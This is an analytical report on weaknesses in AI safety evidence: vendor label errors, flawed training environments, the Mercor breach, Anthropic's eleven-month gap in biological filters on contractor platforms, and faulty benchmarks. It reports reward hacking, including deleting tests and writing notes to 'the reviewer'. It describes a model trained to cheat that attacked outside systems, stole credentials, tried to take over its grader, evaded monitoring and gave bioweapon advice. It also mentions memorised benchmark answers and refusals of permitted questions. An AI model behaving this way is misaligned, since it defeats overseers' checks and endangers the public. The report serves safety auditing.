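Half of the possible improvement over chance is missing, which fits the fact that the two labellers share only half their harmful prompts.

Duplicate labels can also improve a batch, because the developer can combine them. Snow and colleagues showed in 2008 that pooled judgements from non-experts could match the quality of experts' judgements on language tasks. Pooling works when people make different mistakes. The contractor who chose bad answers on purpose doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too, and that may be right if the others were honest.

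Pooling labels doesn't help if the labellers all consult the same chatbot. Their answers will match and kappa will go up, but voting won't remove the chatbot's errors. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured how strongly AI suggestions influence people in an experiment with 410 labellers and more than 7,000 labels on subjective questions. Labellers who saw a language model's suggested answers worked no faster than the others, but they felt more confident and their labels moved towards the model's. A buyer who sees agreement jump from one batch to the next should probably ask what changed.

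The experiment also shows that using such labels for evaluation can overstate a model's performance. When the researchers scored a model against the AI-assisted labels, its F1 score rose by as much as 0.56 on some labels. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. The score rose because the annotators had seen a model's answers, not because the model had improved.

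For the same reason, the experts who check a vendor's work should not see the vendor's labels first. These experts, whom the developer trusts, re-label a random sample from scratch before anyone compares the two sets of labels. The sample has to be random because a vendor that chooses which items to show will choose good ones. It should also include plenty of prompts marked "harmless", which are dull to read and easy to skip.

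Finally, the developer checks who did the work. It can ask the vendor for proof of qualifications, compare the time spent on each item with the length of the text, and interview a few labellers about their reasoning. Screenshots and keystroke logs reveal more, but they intrude on workers' privacy and miss anything done on a second device. The most useful measure, which is also inexpensive, is to attach a code to every label identifying the person who made it. If the vendor dismisses someone, the developer can then remove that person's labels, have others redo them, and see which models used them. Without the codes, the developer has to treat the whole batch as suspect.

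### A filter that looks better than it is

A small labelling error can undermine a safeguard claim, as this invented example shows. A developer has built a filter to block harmful prompts and wants to state its recall, the share of harmful prompts that it catches. It collects 10,000 prompts, of which 200 are harmful, and sends them to a vendor for labelling. The vendor labels 160 of the harmful prompts correctly but marks the other 40 harmless. It labels all the harmless prompts correctly. The developer then runs the filter on the prompts.

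| Truly harmful prompts | Number | Filter catches | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor marked "harmful" | 160 | 152 | 95% |
| Vendor marked "harmless" | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| All | 200 | 162 | 81% |

The developer knows only the top row, so it writes 95 per cent in the safety case. The filter actually catches 81 per cent of harmful prompts, which is the average of the two rates weighted by the shares of harmful prompts the vendor found and missed (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 25). It therefore lets through 19 per cent, nearly four times the 5 per cent the developer expects.

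The vendor's mistakes distort the recall estimate only because the filter does badly on the same prompts. If the filter had caught 38 of the 40, its true recall would have been 95 per cent after all. But labellers and filters often struggle with the same prompts, such as requests written in slang or spread over a long story. If the developer trained the filter on earlier labels from the same vendor, the filter will also have learned to miss what the vendor's labellers miss, which is another common-cause failure.

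The 10 prompts that the filter caught but the vendor wrongly marked harmless look like false alarms in the developer's records. If the developer adjusts the filter to reduce these false alarms, the filter will become more likely to let harmful prompts through.

Checks on the labels may not reveal any of this. Suppose an expert re-reads a random 300 of the 9,840 prompts marked harmless. By the same arithmetic as for planted documents, the chance of meeting none of the 40 errors is

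$$\left(1 - \frac{300}{9840}\right)^{40} \approx 0.29.$$

So an audit of 300 prompts would find no errors more than a quarter of the time. The expert would have to read about 710 prompts for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Even if the expert found no errors in 300, there could still be as many as 96 missed prompts, at 95 per cent confidence. If the filter caught none of those, its recall would be 152 out of 256, or 59 per cent. A developer that found no errors in this audit would therefore not have enough evidence to claim 95 per cent recall.

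Kappa would not reveal the problem either. If experts re-labelled all 10,000 prompts correctly, they would agree with the vendor on 99.6 per cent of them, and kappa would be about 0.89, which most researchers would call excellent. Kappa measures agreement over the whole batch, while the safeguard claim depends on a small subset of the prompts.

The expert's time is better spent elsewhere, and the easiest place to start is the apparent false alarms, which contain 10 of the 40 errors. Both the vendor and the filter missed the other 30, so the developer needs a third way to rank the prompts, such as a classifier from an unrelated source. If that classifier put 20 of the 30 among its 1,000 most suspicious prompts, an expert who read a random 300 of those would expect to find about six, and would have less than a one in a thousand chance of finding none. Thiel searched LAION-5B in the same way.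 The developer should still read a random sample of the lower-ranked prompts, because otherwise it can't estimate how many errors the ranking missed.

### Anthropic's frozen environments

Training environments need similar checks, but mistakes in them can do more harm. An environment sets a task and scores the model's attempt, and the score determines which behaviour training strengthens. For example, a programming task might give full marks when a set of tests passes. A model that deletes the tests, or writes code that prints the expected answers without computing them, might then score as well as one that solved the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking, and a model that succeeds at it during training will do it more.

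Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case of this going wrong. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive caveats to its answers to raise its score on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before these habits appeared, changed the environments and resumed training. Three days is a small loss, but a developer can keep it that small only by monitoring training closely and saving earlier checkpoints.

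By spring, Anthropic was making new environments faster than its systems could vet them. Software reviewed every environment before and during training, but a person had to decide each flagged case, and problems arrived faster than staff could handle them. Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Developers try to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its actual reasoning.

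In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. The freeze did not apply to training as a whole, and it was separate from the several-week pause that Anthropic imposed on higher-risk environments after security incidents in July. During the freeze, engineers rebuilt the underlying software so that every environment had to follow a common specification, and the people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Each one had to pass a rebuilt review and receive a new certification before it could enter another training run.

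"More than 10 per cent" covers only the faults Anthropic found. As with the 160 prompts that the vendor marked harmful in the example, nobody can tell from the figure how many others there were. Anthropic acknowledges that its detection misses some flawed environments. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left bad environments in training longer than they should have been. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

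Stricter criteria may help, but Anthropic could also audit dismissals like any other label, since each one marks an environment as fine. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms can dismiss every flag and usually be right, just as labellers who see mostly harmless prompts can usually be right by marking them all harmless. Adding environments with known faults to the queue without telling reviewers would show how often they dismiss real faults. A second reviewer could judge a random sample of dismissed flags without knowing the first decision, and checking a random sample of environments that the software never flagged would give some idea of what it misses.

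### Training a model on 80 bad environments

Anthropic also tested what flawed environments do to a model. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's larger models, on 80 of the company's real environments. In each environment, either a model had cheated during a real training run or a quality review had found a way to cheat. The researchers called the resulting model Hacker-Opus.

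The researchers then put Hacker-Opus into simulations based on security incidents from that summer, in which another language model played the part of the computer systems. In one, they told Hacker-Opus that it had access to the real internet and must not touch anything outside the exercise. It attacked an outside organisation's systems anyway, after describing them as real. In another, it stole credentials and tried to take over the program that was grading it. In other tests, it gave advice on making bioweapons because a grader rewarded that, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. Before this training, the same model never made an unauthorised attack in the simulations, and Anthropic reports that none of the public Claude models it tested misbehaved to the same degree.

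The most awkward finding for a safety case is that Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved when there was no sign of a grader and when bad behaviour wouldn't have earned a high score. Qi and colleagues say it would be very hard to recognise the model as misaligned from ordinary behavioural tests. Testing the model directly can make up for a supplier's faulty statement about filtered text, but it is therefore a weaker fallback when the training environments are in doubt. A developer could get good results on the usual alignment tests and still have a misaligned model, so it has to check the environments themselves.

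The experiment's relevance to ordinary models is debatable. The researchers chose all 80 environments because models could cheat in them, whereas a production run mixes bad environments with many sound ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show what proportion of bad environments is dangerous, such as whether 2 per cent is acceptable or 10 per cent is too high. The researchers mainly compared the model with its earlier version from before the extra training, so some of the change might come from more reinforcement learning of any kind. The public models make that less likely, since they have also had a lot of reinforcement learning. The experiment also took place entirely in simulation, and the researchers found no evidence that the model tried to preserve itself or sabotage research.

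Anthropic suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents and that gaps in it contributed to the ones that occurred. The experiment is consistent with both suspicions but doesn't establish either. Qi and colleagues call reward hacking only "a plausible risk factor" behind the recent incidents.

### Accepting an environment from a vendor

Anthropic doesn't say how many of its environments came from outside vendors. It writes of "producing" environments and of asking their owners to fix what "they'd built", which suggests that staff made many of them, but an employee can also own an environment that a vendor delivered. The freeze is therefore good evidence about how environments fail, but it doesn't provide any about whether purchased environments fail more often than those built in-house.

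A buyer has less evidence about the quality of labels or environments because it didn't watch the vendor build them. "Carol", who uses one chatbot to write a scenario and another to create its files, could easily produce a task that can't be completed honestly because the files contradict the instructions. Anthropic identifies tasks that are impossible without cheating, and tasks where cheating works, as disproportionately large causes of misaligned behaviour.

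Some faults are easy to find on delivery. The buyer can submit a correct solution, which should get full marks, and an empty one, which should get none. If nobody can produce a correct solution, the buyer returns the environment. Then the buyer tells a capable model to get the highest score it can by any means, and has someone read the highest-scoring attempts to check whether they solved the task. Qi and colleagues recommend attacking environments this way and also monitoring what models do during training, because the attacks will miss some ways of cheating.

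Monitoring also has to continue because next year's model may easily cheat in an environment where this year's model can't, even if the environment hasn't changed. A certificate should therefore identify both the version of the environment and the model that attacked it, and a developer that moves to a stronger model should run the attack again before relying on the old result.

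## Two failures at suppliers of human feedback

A buyer can inspect labels and environments when they arrive, but it has much less control over the vendor's computers or what the vendor's workers do with the models they are paid to talk to. In the spring of 2026, hackers broke into Mercor, the company that had dismissed contractors for using chatbots, and Anthropic found that its vendors' contractors had used Claude for eleven months without the filters that block help with biological weapons.

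### The breach at Mercor

Mercor disclosed the breach at the end of March 2026. Fortune (2026) linked it to LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library that connects applications to AI services. Attackers had obtained a LiteLLM maintainer's login and used it to publish two malicious versions on PyPI, the public site for downloading Python packages. Those versions stayed up for roughly 40 minutes, according to Briefly's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. The added code stole passwords and access keys. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

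It is unclear how much data the thieves took from Mercor. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to be selling about four terabytes of it, according to Particle.news' *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Breach Tied to LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack*. A sample that TechCrunch examined included references to Slack data and videos that seemed to show workers talking to Mercor's AI systems, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*. Fortune mentioned unconfirmed reports that the stolen data included customers' datasets and details of their secret projects.

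Contractors had filed at least seven class actions by 23 April, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). They allege that the breach exposed recordings of their job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers. Mercor called the claims speculative. If the screenshots did leak, the monitoring that helps a buyer know who did the work also created data that was stolen, quite possibly including images of customers' tasks.

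Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated. The pause may have become permanent, since Dina wrote in July that the breach at Mercor had "cost it Meta" (*Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, 2026). OpenAI kept its projects running. According to Benzinga, OpenAI said that the breach did not affect its users' data and that it was reviewing whether outsiders had seen its proprietary datasets. Anthropic was also investigating, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

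### Exposed data and altered data

These statements are about whether outsiders saw something secret. Customers also need to know whether anyone altered the data they bought. That depends partly on what the stolen credentials allowed. A thief with read-only access can copy a batch of labels, but would need write access to change "harmful" to "harmless" before the customer collects the batch.

Social Media Today raised the possibility that the hack had compromised data integrity. The statements the press quoted from Mercor, Meta and OpenAI don't address this. There is no public evidence that anyone altered a delivery, and a group that wants to sell stolen data has little reason to tamper with it. But that is a guess about motive, and several people may have had the credentials. A customer with good records can check whether the data it received was altered.

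Exposure can also damage a safety case, even if no files were altered. If the stolen material includes private test questions, they may end up online and then in the next model's training text, which would make its score on them much less meaningful. Instructions to labellers could show an attacker which requests a filter treats as borderline. The security firm Halborn (2026) adds that knowing how OpenAI collects its data could help someone poison it later.

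Altering the feedback data could harm the models themselves, as well as the evidence about them. The poisoning experiments required few planted examples, so an attacker would not need to change much.

### The impact assessment a customer would need

An impact assessment means finding which models, results and claims a supplier's failure affects, and deciding what to do about each. For a breach like Mercor's, the first step is to establish when someone could have tampered with the data. Companies could download the malicious code only during the 40 minutes it was on PyPI, but tampering would have been possible from when Mercor installed the code until Mercor cancelled every credential the code might have copied. If Mercor can't say when it cancelled the last of them, the customer has to assume a late date.

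The customer then lists every delivery it received in that window and every older delivery it downloaded again during the window. It also lists batches that were still in progress at the time, because an attacker could have changed the early part of a batch that arrived weeks later.

Next, the customer compares the deliveries with stored copies. This is easy for a file that arrived before the window, provided the customer hashed it on arrival. For a file that arrived during the window, that hash shows only that nothing has changed since delivery. The customer needs a copy from further upstream, such as a backup that the stolen credentials couldn't reach or a log of each answer as the contractor submitted it. Without one, it must have experts re-label a sample. The sample will also contain ordinary mistakes, so the customer should compare its error rate with the same vendor's rate before the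 window. An attacker who altered only a few labels would barely change the error rate, so the experts should concentrate on the labels an attacker would most want to change.

After that, the customer traces each delivery to the training runs and tests that used it, directly or indirectly. Developers often use preference ratings to train a reward model, which predicts the score a human would give and then scores millions of answers during the main model's training. A bad batch can therefore affect a model that was never trained on it. The customer also has to trace the labels to any filters trained on them and any benchmarks built from them.

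The customer then decides whether to keep, re-check or exclude each delivery. The table shows what a hypothetical customer might decide if its vendor was vulnerable to tampering from the 10th to the 20th of a month.

| Delivery | Received | What the customer finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 ratings, used to train the current model | 3rd | The file in use matches the hash taken on arrival | Keep |
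| 2,000 secret test questions | 5th | The file is intact, but the thieves have a copy | Keep the past results; write new questions for future tests |
| 10,000 "harmful" or "harmless" labels, used to train a filter now in service | 14th | No upstream copy exists | Re-check with outside experts; mark the filter's claim as in doubt until they finish |
| 8,000 ratings, not yet used | 18th | No upstream copy exists | Exclude, and buy them again |

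Only the last batch is easy to exclude. If the experts found tampering in the filter's labels, the customer would have to retrain the filter and measure it again. If a large model had been trained on bad data, the customer would have to restore a checkpoint from before that data was used, unless the damage proved negligible.

A pause like Meta's keeps out new deliveries but doesn't address data already in use. OpenAI's decision to continue could be reasonable if Mercor had closed the breach, though a cautious customer would quarantine new deliveries until it had confirmed this. As far as press reports show, neither company has said publicly whether it carried out the rest of these steps.

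### Eleven months without the biological filters

The other failure involved vendors' access to the models and is described in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August. Since May 2025 Anthropic had protected its more capable models with blocking classifiers, programs that scan a conversation and stop it if it seems to help someone make a biological weapon. In January 2026 Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026) quoted Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calling such protection a "second line of defense" behind the model's training to refuse. The classifiers accounted for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some models.

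When Amodei wrote that, the classifiers had never run on the platforms where vendors' contractors talk to Claude and judge its answers, and they stayed off there until April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the Risk Report says that roughly 50,000 people had access through these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de* (2026) and rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) give the same figures.

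The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations, not just rate fixed answers. They had been vetted by the vendors rather than by Anthropic. According to a passage of the report quoted by The Next Web, many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is Anthropic's category for known, as opposed to novel, chemical and biological weapons. Before April 2026, a CB-1 threat actor could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, according to a footnote.

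The cause was a software setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off the blocking and stopped the classifiers' alerts from being logged, so nobody received any sign that a conversation needed review. Blocking and logging are supposed to back each other up, but one setting disabled both, which makes this a common-cause failure.

Clubic says that Anthropic discovered the gap after publishing its previous Risk Report in February. Neither Clubic nor The Next Web explains how. In April someone outside the company had told it about a different problem on the same platforms. Some of the vendors' workers had exploited a security hole to obtain an API key, which lets a program send requests to a model directly, and used it on models outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks the key also gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, again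 without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and reports that nobody took model weights or customer data.

That tip may have prompted a wider look at the vendor platforms, which would explain why both problems ended in the same month, but this is speculation. Halborn connects unauthorised use of Mythos with the Mercor breach, but that connection is also unconfirmed, and the accounts of the Risk Report name no vendor.

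### The review of past traffic

Since there were no alerts to look up, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message humans had sent in the affected period and flag harmful biological content. The Next Web reports that the model rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either a harmful or an innocent purpose.

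This is good evidence that misuse was not common. Suppose, for illustration, that Sonnet 5 detects only half of the conversations in which someone is seeking a weapon. If ten unconnected people had each had one such conversation, it would have had about a one in a thousand chance of missing all ten. The evidence is much weaker for one careful person. Someone who can phrase one request innocently enough to evade the classifier can probably do the same with the next twenty, so the misses are not independent.

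Setting aside the red-teaming transcripts is awkward because red-teaming is the role the footnote suggests a malicious applicant could have used. Asking for dangerous material would have been part of that person's job. If the 30 transcripts that staff read came from the 378 flagged ones, and five of the 378 came from such a person, there was a 66 per cent chance that staff read none of the five. Even if none of the 30 was malicious, as many as 34 of the 378 could have been, at 95 per cent confidence. Reading all 378 would have taken little effort and would have shown whether any were visibly malicious. But a malicious red-teamer may write exactly what an honest one does, in which case only checks on the person would help.

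Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to rud.is, Anthropic reasoned that real help with a weapon takes sustained interaction over weeks. That is plausible, but a person can spread weeks of work over many short conversations, and these contractors had thousands of exchanges each. rud.is also notes that elsewhere in the Risk Report, Anthropic argues for keeping customers' data for 30 days because steps towards a weapon can look harmless in single requests and dangerous only when many are viewed together. By the same reasoning, if the reviewers judged each vendor transcript separately, they could have missed a project that was visible only across all of one contractor's transcripts.

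Searching only the human messages can also miss harmful model output that follows a harmless message such as "go on". The review was possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts.

### Coverage as a premise of a safeguard claim

Nothing in this episode suggests that the classifiers worked badly where they ran. A safeguard claim that rests on a filter needs a premise about accuracy, that the filter catches nearly all harmful requests, and a premise about coverage, that every harmful request reaches the filter. Anthropic's coverage premise was false. If $r$ is the filter's recall and $c$ is the share of harmful requests that pass through it, the share it blocks is

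$$b = c \times r.$$

With a recall of 95 per cent and full coverage, the filter blocks 95 per cent of harmful requests. Suppose 1 per cent of the developer's traffic skips the filter. Because $c$ is a share of harmful requests, and the people who make them choose their route, it can be far lower than 0.99. The filter would still block 94 per cent of harmful requests only if they skipped it at the same rate as other traffic. For someone who takes a job at a vendor to get unfiltered access, $c$ and $b$ are both zero. A claim about catastrophic harm has to hold for that person as well as for the average user.

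More testing of the filter would not have revealed this. When Anthropic later retrained its biology classifier for another model, it verified that the new version would still generally trigger on harmful content. A classifier can pass that accuracy test even if a setting elsewhere keeps traffic from reaching it. Anthropic's February report had a section on universal jailbreaks, prompts that reliably get past a model's safeguards, so the company had looked at whether an attacker could defeat the filters. But Anthropic wrote in its later report that the February one "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

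"Contractors can reach the model without the filter" is a good example of a defeater, because anyone with access to a vendor platform could have checked it in minutes. The developer first has to list every route to the model: its apps and public API, resellers, staff tools, outside testers and labelling platforms. Then it regularly sends a harmless test prompt, written to set off the filter, down each route and confirms that the filter blocks it and that an alert arrives. It can also check that the number of exchanges on each route matches the number the classifier read.

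The lack of alerts could have revealed the problem. Red-teamers were using these platforms, so a working system would have produced alerts regularly. Sonnet 5's 1,197 flags over eleven months average three or four a day, including flags from Anthropic's own teams on the same infrastructure. The blocking classifiers might have flagged more or fewer, but a long run of zeros from people whose job was to ask dangerous questions should have made someone suspicious. To notice it, someone would have had to count the alerts for each route separately, because the missing ones would hardly show in a company-wide total.

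### The corrected rating

In February, Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping someone make a known chemical or biological weapon as very low. It now says the risk at that time was low, which Clubic renders as low but not negligible. In a separate, better-known change, the report also raised the rating for misalignment from very low to low, after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

It makes sense to raise the risk estimate despite finding no misuse, because the February rating assumed controls that did not exist on part of the traffic. The company also concludes more broadly that there is now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", which seems right. A gap of this size lasted eleven months in a safeguard the company cares about and pays a lot for, so readers should put less trust in its other statements about coverage until someone has tested them route by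 route.

Critics mostly accept Anthropic's facts but disagree about how much they matter. The Next Web considers the gap the most serious thing in the document and complains that no outsider has reviewed it. According to rud.is, a failure that silenced its own logging "is not a minor incident regardless of outcome". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) thinks the correction suggests there may be other errors and makes the report's other "very low" ratings harder to believe. He was still moderately reassured by the report as a whole, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all.

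Anthropic says it disclosed these failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards when the report came out. OpenAI and Meta also bought human feedback from outside vendors, and sending a few test prompts through those vendors' platforms would take very little effort.

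## Errors in outside benchmarks

Unlike Anthropic's missing filters, which were a fault in one company's systems, a fault in a published benchmark affects every developer that cites it, because they all rely on the same tasks and answer key. In 2026, audits of three well-known benchmarks found that between a sixth and two-fifths of the tasks had serious faults.

### A missed alarm

Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards once a model passes 70 per cent of a 100-task benchmark. Its latest model passes 56 tasks, so the developer states in its safety case that the model is below the threshold. Later someone discovers that 30 of the tasks have faulty tests that reject every correct solution. All 56 passes must have come from the other 70 tasks, so the model's score on valid tasks is 80 per cent, and the developer should already have added the safeguards.

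If $s$ is the reported score and $b$ is the share of tasks that nothing can pass, the score on valid tasks is

$$v = \frac{s}{1 - b}.$$

Because 30 of the 100 tasks were faulty, the highest possible score was 70 per cent, and only a model that passed every valid task would have reached the developer's threshold. To act when a model passed 70 per cent of the valid tasks, the developer would have needed to set the threshold at 49 per cent.

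The 80 per cent is an estimate of what the model would score on a repaired benchmark. Complicated tasks are easier to specify badly, so the faulty ones may be harder than average even after repair. If someone fixed all 30, the model could pass any number of them, for a total between 56 and 86. It would stay below the threshold only if it passed fewer than 14 of them.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, published in 2023, tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. Each task comes from a problem already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. It passes if its own fix satisfies a set of hidden tests.

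OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove flawed tasks from SWE-bench. With the original authors' help, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each one, and discarded every task in which any of the three found a serious problem. This removed 68.3 per cent of the tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the remainder as SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-4o's best score rose from 16 per cent on the original set to 33.2 per cent on the new one. Some of the gain came from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

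The screening still missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138 tasks reviewed, or about 82. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team re-checked any fault they reported. Most often, the tests required a detail that the description never mentioned. One task fails any solution that doesn't contain a function called "get_annotation", a name the model has no way of knowing. Other tests check for work that the description doesn't ask for. In one such task, the original repair solved three problems, but the description mentions only one.

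The figure of 59.4 per cent covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, which its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Tasks that reject correct solutions will be concentrated in that group. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4 per cent of the full 500, which is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362. Few of those can be impossible if o3 kept solving them. They could more easily have tests so lax that a wrong repair passes, a fault that can't be found by auditing only the tasks a model fails.

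OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers, because the projects are public and their code and release notes end up in training text. To test what models remembered, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini produced the details of one repair when given only the task's identification number.

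The two faults interact. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one showed that it remembered a detail from the project's release notes that the task didn't mention. A model's score on such a task depends more on its memory than on its skill. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same.

### The autonomy ratings

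OpenAI had used these scores as safety evidence. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks, it then rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in several categories, including Model Autonomy. In August 2024 it wrote that SWE-bench was "one of several evaluations" for tracking the Medium level in that category. That December, OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) reported o1's score of 40.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified alongside its other autonomy test results. o1 must have rated below Medium, because OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, from January 2025, calls o3-mini the first model to reach Medium on autonomy, which it attributes to better coding and research engineering.

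The benchmark supported the inability claim that o1 lacked Medium-level autonomy. If 16.4 per cent of the tasks were impossible, o1 scored about 49 per cent on the valid tasks, not 41. That difference probably wouldn't have changed the rating by itself, since OpenAI also considered other tests, but the error made the model look safer than it was.

It is less clear how much weight the benchmark had later. In April 2025 OpenAI moved to a second version of the framework, and the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* lists AI Self-improvement, but not autonomy, among the tracked categories. The February 2026 audit still described tracking autonomous software engineering as an important part of the framework.

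### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It is a set of longer tasks from Scale AI, a company that sells training data. The next day, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* criticised the choice. A later commenter had audited the whole set and found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. The commenter told the maintainers but got no reply.

OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July, more than four months after recommending the benchmark. The audit covers the 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An automated check of the instructions, tests and models' attempts flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined and ran the code for those 286, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 broken. A separate review of the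 same 286 tasks, with five engineers looking at each, found 249 broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

OpenAI reports these counts as 27.4 and 34.1 per cent of the benchmark, and estimates that about 30 per cent is broken. Both percentages assume that none of the 445 unflagged tasks is faulty. If 5 per cent of them were, there would be another 22 faulty tasks. The counts could also be too high. OpenAI sensibly told the engineers to form an opinion before reading the software's analysis, but the software had flagged every task they saw, so they may have come to expect faults. Mixing in some unflagged tasks, as with the planted items in a label audit, would have tested for both errors.

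The 30 per cent of tasks called "broken" must include some that a model can pass, since a score of 80.3 per cent would otherwise be impossible. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the tasks was tests that accepted incomplete work. Models also looked up answers. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports that the coding-tool maker Cursor found Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the repair from the project's history or the web in 63 per cent of the tasks it passed. Its score reportedly fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent when Cursor sealed the history and restricted web access. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking service Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark because of similar copying.

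### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that specialists wrote for Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch keeps nearly all of them private. A program marks each answer against a key.

Epoch AI itself found the errors in its FrontierMath benchmark, and it reviewed every problem instead of starting with those that models failed. In May 2026 it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted check had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a human review would follow. Epoch released a second version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that 135 problems were corrected and 12 removed, together 42 per cent of the original 350. This figure doesn't need adjusting for selection, though the AI and the reviewers may both have missed some errors.

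Epoch had expected far fewer errors, estimating a rate of 7 per cent when it launched FrontierMath. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in only 2 per cent of problems and assumed 10 per cent to be cautious. A developer that made the same 10 per cent allowance in a safety case would have had reason to consider it cautious, but it would have been too low.

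The corrections had a large effect on scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50 per cent on Tiers 1 to 3, the main set, and 38 per cent on the harder Tier 4. On the corrected problems it scored 82 and 59 per cent, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko. The formula from the invented example predicts 87 and 61 per cent, close to these scores, so most of the faulty problems probably rejected correct answers.

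Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all the models' scores rose while their rankings stayed similar. Someone choosing the best model for mathematics would have lost little by using the old version of the benchmark. But safety thresholds usually depend on the score itself, so the same error could have badly misled a developer.

### Errors that raise scores

Leaked answers and lax tests make a model look more capable than it is. If a safety case claims that the model is unable to do something dangerous, this is the safer kind of error, since the worst likely result is that the developer adds unnecessary protections. Inflated scores are more dangerous when a high score is reassuring, as on a benchmark that measures how often a model refuses harmful requests. A model that has memorised those requests may refuse them all and still comply with new ones.

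When a benchmark has both kinds of error, they don't reliably cancel out. Suppose that in the invented example the model had memorised the answers to 10 of the 56 tasks it passed. Counting those 10 as failures gives a score of 46 out of 70, or 66 per cent, which is below the threshold. Excluding them gives 46 out of 60, or 77 per cent, which is above it. The model may have been able to solve some of the 10 without having memorised the answers, and the developer can find out only by giving it new tasks.

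Some errors in biology and chemistry tests raise scores, and others lower them. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model can raise its score on WMDP-Bio by choosing the longest answer, so a model that gets 50 per cent may know almost none of the biology.

Refusals lower benchmark scores when testers count them as failures. The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent when the independent tester Vals AI gave it GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. When Vals counted refusals as failures instead, the score fell to 55.56 per cent. Neither figure measures what Fable 5 knows, so a developer that wants to claim that a model lacks a capability needs to test a version that doesn't refuse.

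Technical failures can also lower a model's score. When Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4 of FrontierMath in July 2025, connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally had to mark those as wrong. Grok 4 scored 2 per cent.

### Who owns the problems

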